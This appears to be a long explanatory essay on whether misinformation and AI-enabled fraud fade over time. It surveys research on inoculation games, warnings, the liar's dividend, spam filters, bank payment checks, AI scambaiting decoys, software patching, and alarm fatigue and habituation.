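The effect of the game *Bad News* on how people rate fake headlines fades within months, and critics doubt that it ever improved discernment. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. They treated each point on the participants' rating scale in turn as the cutoff between "true" and "fake" and counted the correct and incorrect answers at each, which let them measure discernment separately from overall suspicion. Where the true and fake headlines were comparable, both games made players more suspicious of all the headlines without improving their discernment.

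The reanalysis included the two *Bad News* experiments that Maertens and colleagues published in 2021. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, reports large shifts in response bias in both experiments (Cohen's d of 1.40 and 0.87), but no significant change in discernment in either. Some of what the players lost over the following months may therefore have been suspicion rather than discernment.

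Four teams of students at a Canadian university repeated an earlier experiment on the *Bad News* game, using more true tweets than the original (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023, *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*). Among players, belief in false tweets fell (d = 0.58), but so did belief in true ones (d = 0.51). Only one of the four teams found that belief in false tweets fell significantly more than belief in true ones.

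The inoculation researchers replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which used the critics' distinction to reanalyse 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos consistently improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general.

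Researchers disagree partly about which experiments are fair tests. In the first large study of *Bad News*, with about 14,000 players, discernment improved slightly. Critics discount this because the true headlines had been all over the news, so players already gave them nearly the highest possible rating and could hardly become more suspicious of them. A study of 1,002 people in India found a larger improvement, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the sets in the opposite order, and found no significant change in discernment or bias. Their experiment was too small to rule out a slight benefit.

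Adding exercises with feedback can also improve the games. In an experiment with 2,558 people, those who only played *Bad News* became more suspicious (d = 0.35) but no more discerning. Those who also did the exercises became less suspicious than that group (d = 0.16), and their discernment improved slightly (d = 0.06). Inoculation probably can improve discernment a little, but the evidence that the original game does so on its own is weak.

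### Warnings that make people doubt the truth

Other common remedies also lower belief in true claims. In 2022, about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong took part in experiments that tested two versions each of fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in false claims, but four also lowered belief in true ones. In Poland, only the two kinds of fact-check lowered belief in false claims, while four of the six versions lowered belief in true ones. None had a significant effect in Hong Kong. Only the American fact-checks improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

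When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. A single warning may therefore do little lasting harm. But because people forget warnings so quickly, organisations have to repeat them, which could also renew the distrust.

Warnings about AI seem to have a similar effect. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video about how people can use AI to make political disinformation. Participants then judged four genuine news items and four AI-generated ones. Those who saw the video had 16% higher odds of calling an item fake, which would raise a share of 50% to about 54%. The increase was similar for genuine and AI-generated items, and viewers got no better at telling them apart. Many viewers said the video scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

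The evidence for a shift in bias is not very strong, because the difference in c between the groups was not statistically significant. Even the people who saw no video could barely tell genuine items from fake ones, so a warning without practical advice had little skill to build on.

More specific lessons can help people recognize fake images without making them distrust real ones. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans, including examples of common errors in AI images and practice with feedback. The lessons improved recognition of fake images by up to 13 percentage points, and people trusted real images as much as before. Some earlier lessons on AI images had made people doubt real ones too.

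People may also be less suspicious than they say. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) asked two groups which answer they preferred when they couldn't tell whether an image was real. In the first group 70% chose "AI-generated", and in the second 89% did. Yet when they judged images, half of which were AI-generated, the first group called only about 39% AI and the second about 30%.

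### The liar's dividend

Public distrust helps people deny real evidence. When recordings emerged of the American mayor Jim Fouts insulting women and Black people, he called them "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend".

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured the effect of politicians falsely calling real scandals fake. They ran five experiments with over 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each main party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In most of the experiments, some participants then read an invented statement in which the politician falsely claimed the story was fake. One version said that nobody can know what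 is true these days, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. The control group read no response.

When participants had read about the scandal, both denials reduced opposition to the politician. In the first experiment, 44% of the control group said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who read a denial. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable.

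Video was much harder to deny. Schiff and colleagues tested both statements against video in two experiments, and three of the four tests found no significant gain. The exception was the statement blaming opponents, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. That experiment took place just after an election, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. The share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen from 22% to 8% in less than two years. Convincing AI video has become much easier to make since then, so real video may now be easier to deny.

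The researchers expected these lies to reduce trust in the media, but found no such effect compared with saying nothing. The lies also may not depend on modern technology, since claiming that a story was fake won more support than apologising but not significantly more than a simple denial, which politicians have long used. In a further experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the gain in support.

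### Unanswered phones

Many Americans no longer answer calls from numbers they don't recognise. In a Pew Research Center survey in July 2020, only 19% said they generally answered such calls on their mobile phones. Another 67% said they didn't answer but would check a voicemail, and 14% said they would ignore a voicemail too.

Ignoring calls from unfamiliar numbers avoids many scams, but it also means missing calls that people want. Nearly 23 billion of the robocalls Americans received in 2025 were reminders, notifications and other calls that were neither telemarketing nor suspected scams. Some came from familiar numbers, but a clinic calling from an unfamiliar number looks the same as a scammer.

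Contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic depended on people answering calls from health workers, who asked infected people whom they had met and then warned those contacts. Lash and colleagues, who studied 14 American health agencies in 2020, found that two-thirds of people with COVID-19 either could not be reached for an interview or named no contacts. Unanswered calls explain only part of this, because some people answered but wouldn't name anyone.

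Unanswered calls do more damage when one call depends on another. If contact tracers reach 60% of infected people and then 60% of the contacts those people name, they warn only 36% of all the contacts. The person who ignores a call may lose nothing, but the people their contacts go on to infect are harmed.

A voicemail solves some of these problems. A patient can call back about a test result, but if the hospital was calling to offer a cancelled appointment, it may have gone to someone else by then. Contact tracers have to keep medical details private, so their messages may be vague enough to sound like scams.

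Voicemail is even less useful to pollsters, since few people will call back to answer questions. The response rate for Pew's telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. To complete 1,000 interviews, a pollster would have had to try about 2,800 people at the earlier rate and 16,700 at the later one. The decline began long before the recent growth in robocalls, so distrust of scams is only one of its causes. A poll with a low response rate can still be accurate, unless the few people who answer differ from everyone else in ways the pollster can't correct for. Honest callers can sometimes reach people another way, and Pew has since moved most of its American polls online and recruits participants by post.

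### When distrust protects people

Whether to ignore an unknown call depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that half of all unknown calls are scams and that someone who answers them all would fall for one scam in 500. At the median reported loss of $1,835, each scam call would cost an average of $3.67. Ignoring every unknown call would then be worthwhile only if missing a genuine one cost less than $3.67 on average. Missing a delivery notice probably costs less than that, but missing a call about a biopsy could cost far more.

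An easy way to check who is calling makes distrust much less harmful. If the clinic leaves its name and the patient rings the number on an old appointment letter, they each lose a few minutes to the missed call, and a scammer who leaves a false message gains nothing. This works only if the honest caller can leave a message, already has a number the patient can look up, and can wait for an answer.

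Distrust can even benefit a source that people know to be reliable. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, gave readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* a quiz on telling AI images from real photographs. Readers got only 28% right. Compared with people who took an ordinary news quiz, they trusted all the news outlets in the survey slightly less, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Yet they visited its pages 2.5% more often over the next three days, and they were about a third less likely to cancel their subscriptions over five months.

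Campante and colleagues explain that a trustworthy newspaper becomes more valuable when readers find it harder to check the alternatives themselves. But 94% of the people who took the quizzes already subscribed, and only frequent readers visited more, so the result provides little evidence about people who have no source they trust.

An unknown author has no reputation to rely on. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that readers on Amazon can suspect any book of being AI-generated if nobody can verify where it came from. It also cites experiments in which people gave identical paintings lower ratings when they believed AI had made them. A writer who spent years on a novel can lose sales to this suspicion and has no easy way to disprove it.

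In a war, general distrust can harm witnesses and victims. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, describes how suspicion of deepfakes leads people to reject genuine material. People may not doubt both sides equally. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general suspicion from myside bias, the tendency to accept information more readily when it fits one's own views. Myside bias gives people little protection against fakes, because they can still believe one that favours their own side while dismissing a real video of an attack on the other side.

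## Filters, patches and payment checks as a substitute for immunity

People forget warnings within months, and distrusting everything makes them miss calls and messages they want. A system that stops deceptions before anyone sees them would avoid both problems. Email is the longest test of this idea, since providers have filtered spam (unwanted bulk messages) for more than two decades.

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, predicted that spam would be solved within two years. By December 2006 it had doubled, according to a New York Times headline. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, an article in Communications of the ACM, quotes both and points out that Gates was partly right, because the amount of junk in people's inboxes had stayed tolerable.

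Spam still made up about 45% of all email in 2025, according to Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025*. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If both figures are right, at most about 10,000 of these messages get through a minute, or 14 million a day. Gmail has well over a billion users, so the average user would see fewer than one every two months. Many people would say they see more, perhaps because they and Google disagree about what counts as spam.

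### How a spam filter learns

A spam filter estimates how likely a message is to be spam from features such as its wording, its links and the computer that sent it. Suppose that 45% of incoming mail is spam, and that a certain link appears in 2% of spam and 0.01% of other mail. The chance that a message with this link is spam is

(0.45 × 0.02) / (0.45 × 0.02 + 0.55 × 0.0001) ≈ 99.4%

A spam filter learns partly from its users. When someone marks a message as spam, the provider can use that report to judge similar messages sent to everyone else. Suppose a spammer sends a million copies of an email, one reader in 500 reports it, and the provider blocks it after 20 reports. About 10,000 people receive the email and the other 990,000 never do. Those 990,000 are protected without having learned anything, so their protection doesn't depend on memory, but they are as easy to fool as before if the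 filter fails.

This kind of learning depends on repetition. A campaign of only 5,000 copies would draw about ten reports, too few to trigger the block. AI makes small campaigns cheaper and can write a different message for every recipient. When it does, the filter has to rely on what the messages still share, such as a link or a sender.

Criminals already vary what they send. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from day to day, so a filter that recognised only yesterday's documents would miss most of today's.

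Some dangerous messages also reach people who click on them. In 2025, Kaspersky's software blocked 554 million attempts to follow phishing links, after any earlier filter and the user's own judgement had failed.

### Why spammers kept sending

A harm can be very expensive to society even when the people causing it make little money. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or $1 for every $100 that Americans lost. The cost would have been much higher if companies had not invested in filters.

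Filters may even have increased the amount of spam. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* treats people's attention as an overfished commons, as Herley and Florêncio treated the money that phishers could steal. A filter that blocks half of all spam halves each message's chance of arriving. But the messages that arrive have less competition, and if each earns more than twice as much as before, spam becomes more profitable and spammers send more of it.

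That could happen in a badly crowded inbox, but it is much less likely in a clean one. Someone who used to receive 20 spam emails a week and now receives two won't respond to each of them ten times as often. Once a filter works well, improving it further should make spam less profitable.

The article also objects that a spammer can test a filter by opening an account, sending messages to it and seeing which ones the filter blocks. Criminals can use AI to write and test many versions of a message in the same way.

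### How much blocking is enough

The number of harmful messages that reach people is the number of attempts, A, multiplied by the share that the filter misses:

exposure = A · (1 − q)

Raising the share of attempts blocked from 99% to 99.9% cuts exposure by 90%, but a tenfold rise in attempts would cancel that improvement.

| Attempts | Share blocked | Messages that reach people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 99% | 10,000 |
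| 1 million | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 99.9% | 10,000 |

If attempts double every year, the filter has to halve its miss rate each year to keep exposure constant. A filter that misses 1% now would have to miss only 0.1% in a little over three years. A provider can often reduce misses by blocking anything slightly suspicious, but then it also blocks more genuine mail.

Filters also get worse between updates. Suppose an up-to-date filter misses 0.1% of attempts, and each day criminals move another 1% of their attempts to forms it doesn't recognise. On average, the filter misses about 0.6% of attempts if it is updated daily and about 3.6%, six times as many, if it is updated weekly.

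A filter can therefore keep exposure low as long as its operators improve it at least as fast as attackers increase and change their attempts, and someone keeps paying for this work. Unlike a measles vaccination, which protects a child for life, an email filter would soon leave users exposed if its provider stopped updating it.

### AI music and scientific papers

*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer, a French music streaming service, now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days these make up more than half of all the music it receives, yet they account for only 1 to 3% of streams. Deezer's software looks for signatures that music generators leave in their output. The company labels the tracks it detects and keeps them out of its recommendations, and it plans to let users exclude them from searches before the end of 2026.

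Listeners could hardly do this themselves. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97% could not tell AI music from human music when they heard two AI songs and one real one.

Much of the remaining 1 to 3% of streams comes from software rather than listeners. Streaming services generally divide money according to how often each track is played, so a fraudster can earn money by uploading AI music and having software play it. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and it does not pay for streams it identifies as fake. If the share is still 85%, genuine plays of AI music make up about 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams.

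The filter may be only partly responsible for this. Most new music by unknown artists attracts few listeners anyway, and any AI track that the software misses counts as human music. The software works best on generators whose output Deezer has studied, such as Suno and Udio, although Deezer reports progress in recognising others.

Uploads of AI-generated tracks have kept rising since Deezer began detecting them in early 2025. Uploading costs so little that a fraudster may send the same tracks to every service and make money from those with weaker checks.

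arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before journals review them, has a harder task, because its volunteer moderators have to judge the papers themselves. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports. The later figure brought almost 9,000 support requests, or about one for every four or five papers. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month.

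Submissions still rose by 4% in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). September and October both had 22 weekdays, so the increase was not due to extra weekdays.

The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can get around it by taking turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. It also doesn't affect newcomers who each submit one or two papers. If 1,000 people had been submitting four papers a month, the limit would have removed at most 2,000 papers, or 5% of September's total.

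One month is too short to judge arXiv's submission limit, and submissions might have risen faster without it. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The limit also holds back honest researchers who work quickly. Avasthi (2026) notes that even rejected papers count towards it, and objects that the moderators' time now determines how much science arXiv publishes. Deezer can check more tracks by running its software more often, but arXiv needs more volunteers to check more papers.

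### Checks on payments

A criminal who gets past every filter still has to collect the money, which gives banks a last chance to stop the fraud. Banks often struggle to do so because the victim makes the payment personally, from their usual device and with the right password.

Banks also have less reason to try if the customer bears the loss. In 2023, the three largest banks behind Zelle, an American instant payment service, reimbursed customers only 12% of the time when scammers had tricked them into paying, according to a US Senate investigation cited in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026).

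Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 each, for payments within the country. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers.

UK Finance, which represents the banks, reported losses of about £460 million from these scams in 2023 and £451 million in 2024. The number of cases fell by a fifth in 2024, but the new rule was in force for less than three months of that year, so most of the fall must have had other causes. In the first half of 2025, cases fell again while losses rose by 12% from a year earlier, largely because of investment scams. Banks may have become better at stopping small frauds, or criminals may have turned to wealthier victims.

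Australia set up a National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023 to share information between banks, phone companies and the government. Reported losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024. This is encouraging, but Australian banks were introducing their own delays and warnings at the same time, and some of the drop could reflect fewer victims reporting their losses.

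In July 2025, Singapore's police gained the power to restrict the bank accounts of people who refuse to believe they are being scammed. In October 2025, major banks also began to hold or reject transfers that would quickly drain more than half of a large account. Scam losses had risen from about S$650 million in 2023 to S$1.1 billion in 2024, partly because of a few very large cases. Losses fell by about 13% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, before either measure took effect.

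A hold on a payment gives a frightened customer time to call a relative or the bank. It is less likely to help someone who has spent weeks falling in love with a fraudster and still wants to pay the next day.

National totals combine the effect of one rule with the effects of everything else that changes in the same year. A better test would be to introduce payment holds at some banks before others and compare losses among similar customers.

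### Decoys that answer scammers

*Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* proposed creating many fake email accounts, some of which would reply to spam, so that spammers would waste money working out which customers were real. AI models can now hold such conversations, which is called automated scambaiting. Wasting scammers' time matters less once they use AI too, but they still need an account to receive the money, and a decoy that seems ready to pay can ask for the account details.

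*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) describes a system that wrote to 2,638 scammers' email addresses over five months. ChatGPT wrote most of the messages under ten invented identities, and a person reviewed each one before sending it. About 49% of the scammers replied. Roughly half of the addresses that never answered had already stopped working.

In 466 conversations (17.7% of the total), the scammer revealed a money mule's account. Half of these disclosures came within 3.3 days. The study's headline success rate of 32% counts only scammers who replied.

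The system's operators passed the information to banks and the authorities, but Siadati and colleagues did not report how many accounts the banks closed or how much theft this prevented. The decoys obtained about three disclosures a day, and criminals can recruit new mules.

Scammers would probably become more careful if decoys were common. Satyam and colleagues simulated a scammer who estimates the chance that a contact is a real victim and revises it after each reply. If 30% of contacts are decoys, the estimate starts at 70%. A suspicious reply that a decoy is twice as likely as a real victim to send lowers it to 54%. The scammer gives up when the conversation no longer seems worth continuing.

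In this simulation, decoys at first obtained account details in 22.9% of their conversations. The figure fell to 2.4% when scammers became as good as possible at spotting decoys and the decoys did not improve. Against the same scammers, decoys halfway to perfect imitation succeeded 8.7% of the time. In another series of tests, both sides improved together, and the figure rose to 36.7% when scammers were halfway to perfect detection and decoys were three-quarters of the way to perfect imitation. Satyam and colleagues conclude that defenders gain the advantage if both sides improve at the same pace. But each time they improved both sides in that series, they set the decoys' imitation score higher than the scammers' detection score, so the conclusion depends on how one compares the two scales.

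When the cost of each message fell to an eighth of what it had been, scammers earned more on average, but they also stayed longer in conversations with decoys. The decoys' success rate rose from 21.8% to 32.1%.

Scamming stopped being profitable when about 58% of contacts were decoys, or about 1.4 decoys for every real person. This threshold depends on the gains and costs the researchers assumed. Scammers can dilute the decoys by contacting more people. When the same decoys were spread across eight times as many contacts, the scammers' average return nearly doubled, and they held almost four times as many conversations before they ran out of mule accounts. If AI let scammers write to ten times as many real people, defenders would need ten times as many decoys to keep the same proportion.

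### Finding and patching software flaws

A software patch is closer to lasting immunity than a filter is, because it removes a weakness instead of blocking attempts to exploit it. AI models can help developers find weaknesses before criminals do. They can also help with formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. Such a proof can cover every input of a certain kind, while testing covers only the inputs someone tried.

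Formally verifying software used to take years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project by Anthropic and a company called Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs. Libraries are code that many programs share, so correcting one library can protect many programs.

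Each proof covers only the property someone chose to check. For one library, the proof shows that certain test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not rule out other mistakes and would not stop the experimental AI worm from using a stolen or reused password.

A corrected library protects nobody until developers include it in their programs and owners install the new versions. Many owners install patches late or never, as Conficker and Mozi showed. AI could lengthen this delay by finding flaws faster than people can fix them. Announcing a flaw can also help attackers, since the AI worm could often exploit new flaws once it had the published information.

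Faster patching has its own risks. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), the Associated Press described failures in November 2026 at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by a cyberattack. But organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on such patching.

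If one patch in 500 causes a serious fault, an organisation that installs 50 a year can expect a fault about once a decade. If it installs 1,000 a year, it can expect two faults a year. It can limit the damage by trying each patch on a few machines first, but the other machines stay open to attack until the trial is over.

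## Fatigue and habituation when a harm does not stop

Even with a good filter, people have to take some precautions themselves, and if a harm never stops, they have to keep taking them. People may tire of protecting themselves, stop noticing alarms, or come to see the harm as normal, and politicians may turn to newer problems. Any of these changes can make the harm seem to be burning out, because fewer people report it or talk about it.

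### Getting tired of precautions

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments worried about "pandemic fatigue", a growing weariness that makes people less willing to follow health advice. In *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021) looked for it in 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries and in mobile phone data from 124. They adjusted for changes in the rules, so someone who went out more because a lockdown had ended did not count as less careful.

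Reported physical distancing fell by 15% between the first and sixth months of restrictions, then recovered about 18% of that drop. Mask wearing rose throughout, and by the eighth month it was 48% above its starting level. Masks were scarce at first, which explains some of the rise. But wearing one also takes little effort and can become a habit, while staying away from friends gets harder the longer it lasts.

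The study could not establish why distancing declined. The decline was steeper in rich countries than in poor ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people could no longer afford to stay at home. People may also have come to think the virus was less dangerous. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* gives more direct evidence of fatigue, from surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany. People who felt more fatigue said they followed health advice less. In an experiment with 1,584 people, making participants feel less motivated also reduced their intention to follow the advice, though people do not always act as they intend.

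In *Pandemic fatigue?*, published in January 2021, the psychologists Reicher and Drury argued that talk of fatigue had misrepresented the British public. About 90% of people still followed the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time. Rule-breaking seemed more common than it was because the news reported house parties rather than people staying at home.

The exception was self-isolation, which only about 18% of infected people and their contacts managed. Reicher and Drury blame a lack of money, space and help. During the first lockdown, the poorest people were six times as likely to leave home as the richest, although they were just as motivated to stay in. In New York, where the city offered money, hotel rooms and pet care, as many as 95% of people isolated.

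Both accounts can be right. Someone who used to avoid gatherings "always" and now avoids them "usually" still follows the rules most of the time, but meets more people. R rises in proportion to contacts, so if it starts at 0.95, 10% more contacts would push it above 1.

The BMJ's *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19* (2020) recommends asking whether people have the capability, opportunity and motivation to protect themselves, instead of assuming they are tired. The same questions apply to computer security. Another reminder won't help a shopkeeper who knows that an old, unpatched router is a risk and wants to replace it but can't afford to.

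Fatigue is likely to be a bigger problem for precautions that have no end date. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which acceptance of a lockdown depended mostly on how long it would last, and little on how extensive it was. If fraud is similar, people are more likely to keep up easy habits, such as always calling a relative back before sending money, than to keep treating every message with suspicion, which takes constant effort.

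### Alarms that people stop noticing

People can be willing to act on a warning and still stop noticing it. Psychologists call this habituation, a weaker response to something that keeps repeating.

In one field experiment, 102 students at an American university spent three weeks downloading and rating phone apps. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app required. The researchers had told the students to reject any app whose list included one of four dangerous permissions, such as permission to delete their photos.

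The students saw about five warnings a day, and at first they rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%.

Among students who saw the unchanging design, each further warning lowered the odds of rejecting a dangerous app by about 2.7%. After 71 warnings, the average number over the three weeks, the odds had fallen to about a seventh of their starting level. They partly recovered after a day without warnings.

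Habituation probably explains at least part of the decline. Some students may have sensibly concluded that the warnings were empty, because nothing bad happened to those who accepted a dangerous app. But the same was true of students who saw changing designs, and they remained more careful.

People who get used to everyday notifications can also pay less attention to security warnings, even when they know the difference between the two. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on this effect. Making security warnings look different, or requiring a different action to dismiss them, reduced it.

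Professionals face far more alarms than the students did. Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches the network for attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed over 115 million alerts that one such team, at an American supercomputing centre, received between 2018 and 2022. The team got 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only about 0.01% were related to a successful attack, so an analyst who dismissed an alert unread would almost always have been right.

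The team had nine members. If they had checked every alert by hand, working eight hours a day without a day off, they would have had about 11 seconds for each alert on the quietest days and two on the busiest. In practice, software has handled some of the alerts since 2020.

These figures measure the load on staff, but not whether staff became less attentive over time. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) cites a 2019 study which argued that false alarms do not significantly affect the work of such teams. Interviews with 20 staff in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) suggest a possible reason. Many of the alarms that staff call false correctly report activity that has an innocent explanation, which an experienced analyst may recognise quickly. Still, attention can fail at a critical moment. Security software at the American retailer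 Target raised alerts before criminals stole the company's data, but the security team did not act on them.

AI could make successful attacks harder to pick out. At the supercomputing centre, at least 27% of alerts came from failed attacks. If cheap AI tools made failed attacks ten times as common and nothing else changed, the share of alerts linked to a successful attack would drop from one in 10,000 to about one in 34,000. A correct alert about an AI worm would help only if someone noticed it among the others.

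A lack of alerts does not prove safety either. Yang and colleagues found that network alerts could not have detected four of the 11 successful attacks during this period.

### How the unusual becomes normal

People may stop thinking a harm is worth mentioning even while they still notice it. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how soon this happens with the weather. The researchers took 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted how many in each county mentioned the weather each week. Temperatures had changed by different amounts in different places and seasons since the 1980s, so they could compare people who had experienced unusual temperatures for years with people who had not.

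Unusual cold in a cold season led people to post more about the weather, but this effect disappeared after more than five years of similar cold. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

People's moods did not adjust in the same way. Moore and colleagues also compared positive and negative words in posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years, long after people had stopped remarking on them. Word counts are a rough measure of mood, and Twitter users are not typical of the population. But *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* cites research on suicides and emergency hospital visits that also suggests people have not adapted to rising temperatures.

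A growing harm can seem less and less unusual if people judge it by the recent past. In a hypothetical city, voice-clone frauds start at 100 a month, the monthly number rises by 20 each year, and people compare the present with five years earlier. After five years there are 200 frauds a month, twice as many as people remember. After 20 years there are 500, five times the original number but only a quarter more than the 400 people remember.

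Societies have declared epidemics over while the disease persisted. Americans who routinely ignore unknown callers may have made a similar adjustment to robocalls. Adjusting this way can be reasonable, since nobody can stay alarmed for decades, but it does not reduce the number of victims.

### The issue-attention cycle

Political attention can fade even if a harm gets worse. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs described what he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, experts know about a problem but the public hardly notices it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public and also makes people confident that the government can solve the problem quickly.

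People gradually realise that solving the problem would be expensive and that some of them would have to give up something they like. They become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about it, and a newer issue takes its place. The old problem then gets only occasional bursts of interest, though still more attention than before the alarm, partly because the agencies and programmes the government created usually survive.

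Downs thought that the problems most likely to go through this cycle harm a minority, usually under 15% of the population, and result from arrangements that benefit many other people. He also thought they were not exciting, or no longer exciting. AI-driven fraud fits this description quite well. About 6% of American adults lost money to scams in 2025, according to Gallup, and the cheap calls and instant payments that criminals exploit are useful to everyone else. Kidnapping hoaxes that use cloned voices also become less newsworthy as they become more common. But attempted fraud reaches far more people than successful fraud, which could hold public attention longer than Downs's account suggests.

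Downs relied on his own observations rather than measurements. Peters and Hogwood tested his idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an agency or other body. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade for these changes, during or just after the peak in public concern. Activity then fell, but not to its old level. In the five areas where they could compare the two periods, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

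These changes are only a rough measure of effort, because a reorganisation may move offices without changing what they do. They also do not show whether the problems got smaller. Activity on the environment, the issue Downs had written about, was still at its highest when the data ended, so the data cannot show whether it later declined. The results suggest that a short period of alarm can have a lasting effect if a government uses it to set up an institution.

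### Measures that expire

Many emergency measures have an end date, so that governments cannot keep exceptional powers just because nobody objects. In the United States, for example, a public health emergency lapses after 90 days unless the government renews it. Grants and temporary programmes also run out. DDoS attacks on British targets began to grow again soon after search adverts discouraging them ended.

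A measure that needs regular renewal can lapse when attention fades. If it has a 90% chance of renewal each year, its chance of being renewed ten years in a row is about 35%.

Success can also make a measure seem unnecessary. Suppose phishing spreads between hacked email accounts with an R of 1.2, and an emergency programme lowers R to 0.9. After 20 rounds of infection, new cases fall from 1,000 per round to about 120. If the programme then ends and R returns to 1.2, new cases are back above 1,000 per round after 12 more rounds. Someone who looked only at the fall to 120 might have thought the harm was burning out.

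Lawmakers could instead end a programme only once the harm has fallen, for instance by funding it until losses have stayed below a set level for two years. This would suit a warning campaign or a fraud-reporting service. It would be riskier for powers such as freezing bank accounts or blocking websites, because a government that wanted to keep them could choose a measure of harm that never fell far enough. Lawmakers need to vote regularly on whether to keep those powers, even if the harm continues.

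### Fewer reports or less harm?

The number of recorded cases depends on how many people a harm affects, H, the share of them who notice it, n, and the share of those who report it, r:

recorded cases = H · n · r

Suppose that cloned voices deceive 100,000 people in a year, half of them later realise the voice was fake, and 13% of those report it. The authorities record 6,500 cases. The next year there are 120,000 victims, but the clones are better, so only 40% find out, and 10% of those report it. The authorities record 4,800 cases. The number of victims has risen by 20% while recorded cases have fallen by 26%.

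Publicity can also increase recorded cases while the harm declines. Headlines are an even worse guide to the amount of harm, since editors choose stories partly for their novelty.

Several other measures depend much less on public attention:

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated victim surveys | Losses in a random sample of people, whether or not they told the authorities | Miss deceptions that victims never discover |
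| Test accounts and phone numbers | Attempts that reach an account or number | Do not show how many people lose money, and criminals may learn to avoid them |
| Technical records of attacks and infected machines | Malware and network attacks | Cover only the kinds that researchers know how to detect |
| Bank records of payments to known mule accounts | Money that reaches criminals | Miss accounts that banks have not identified |

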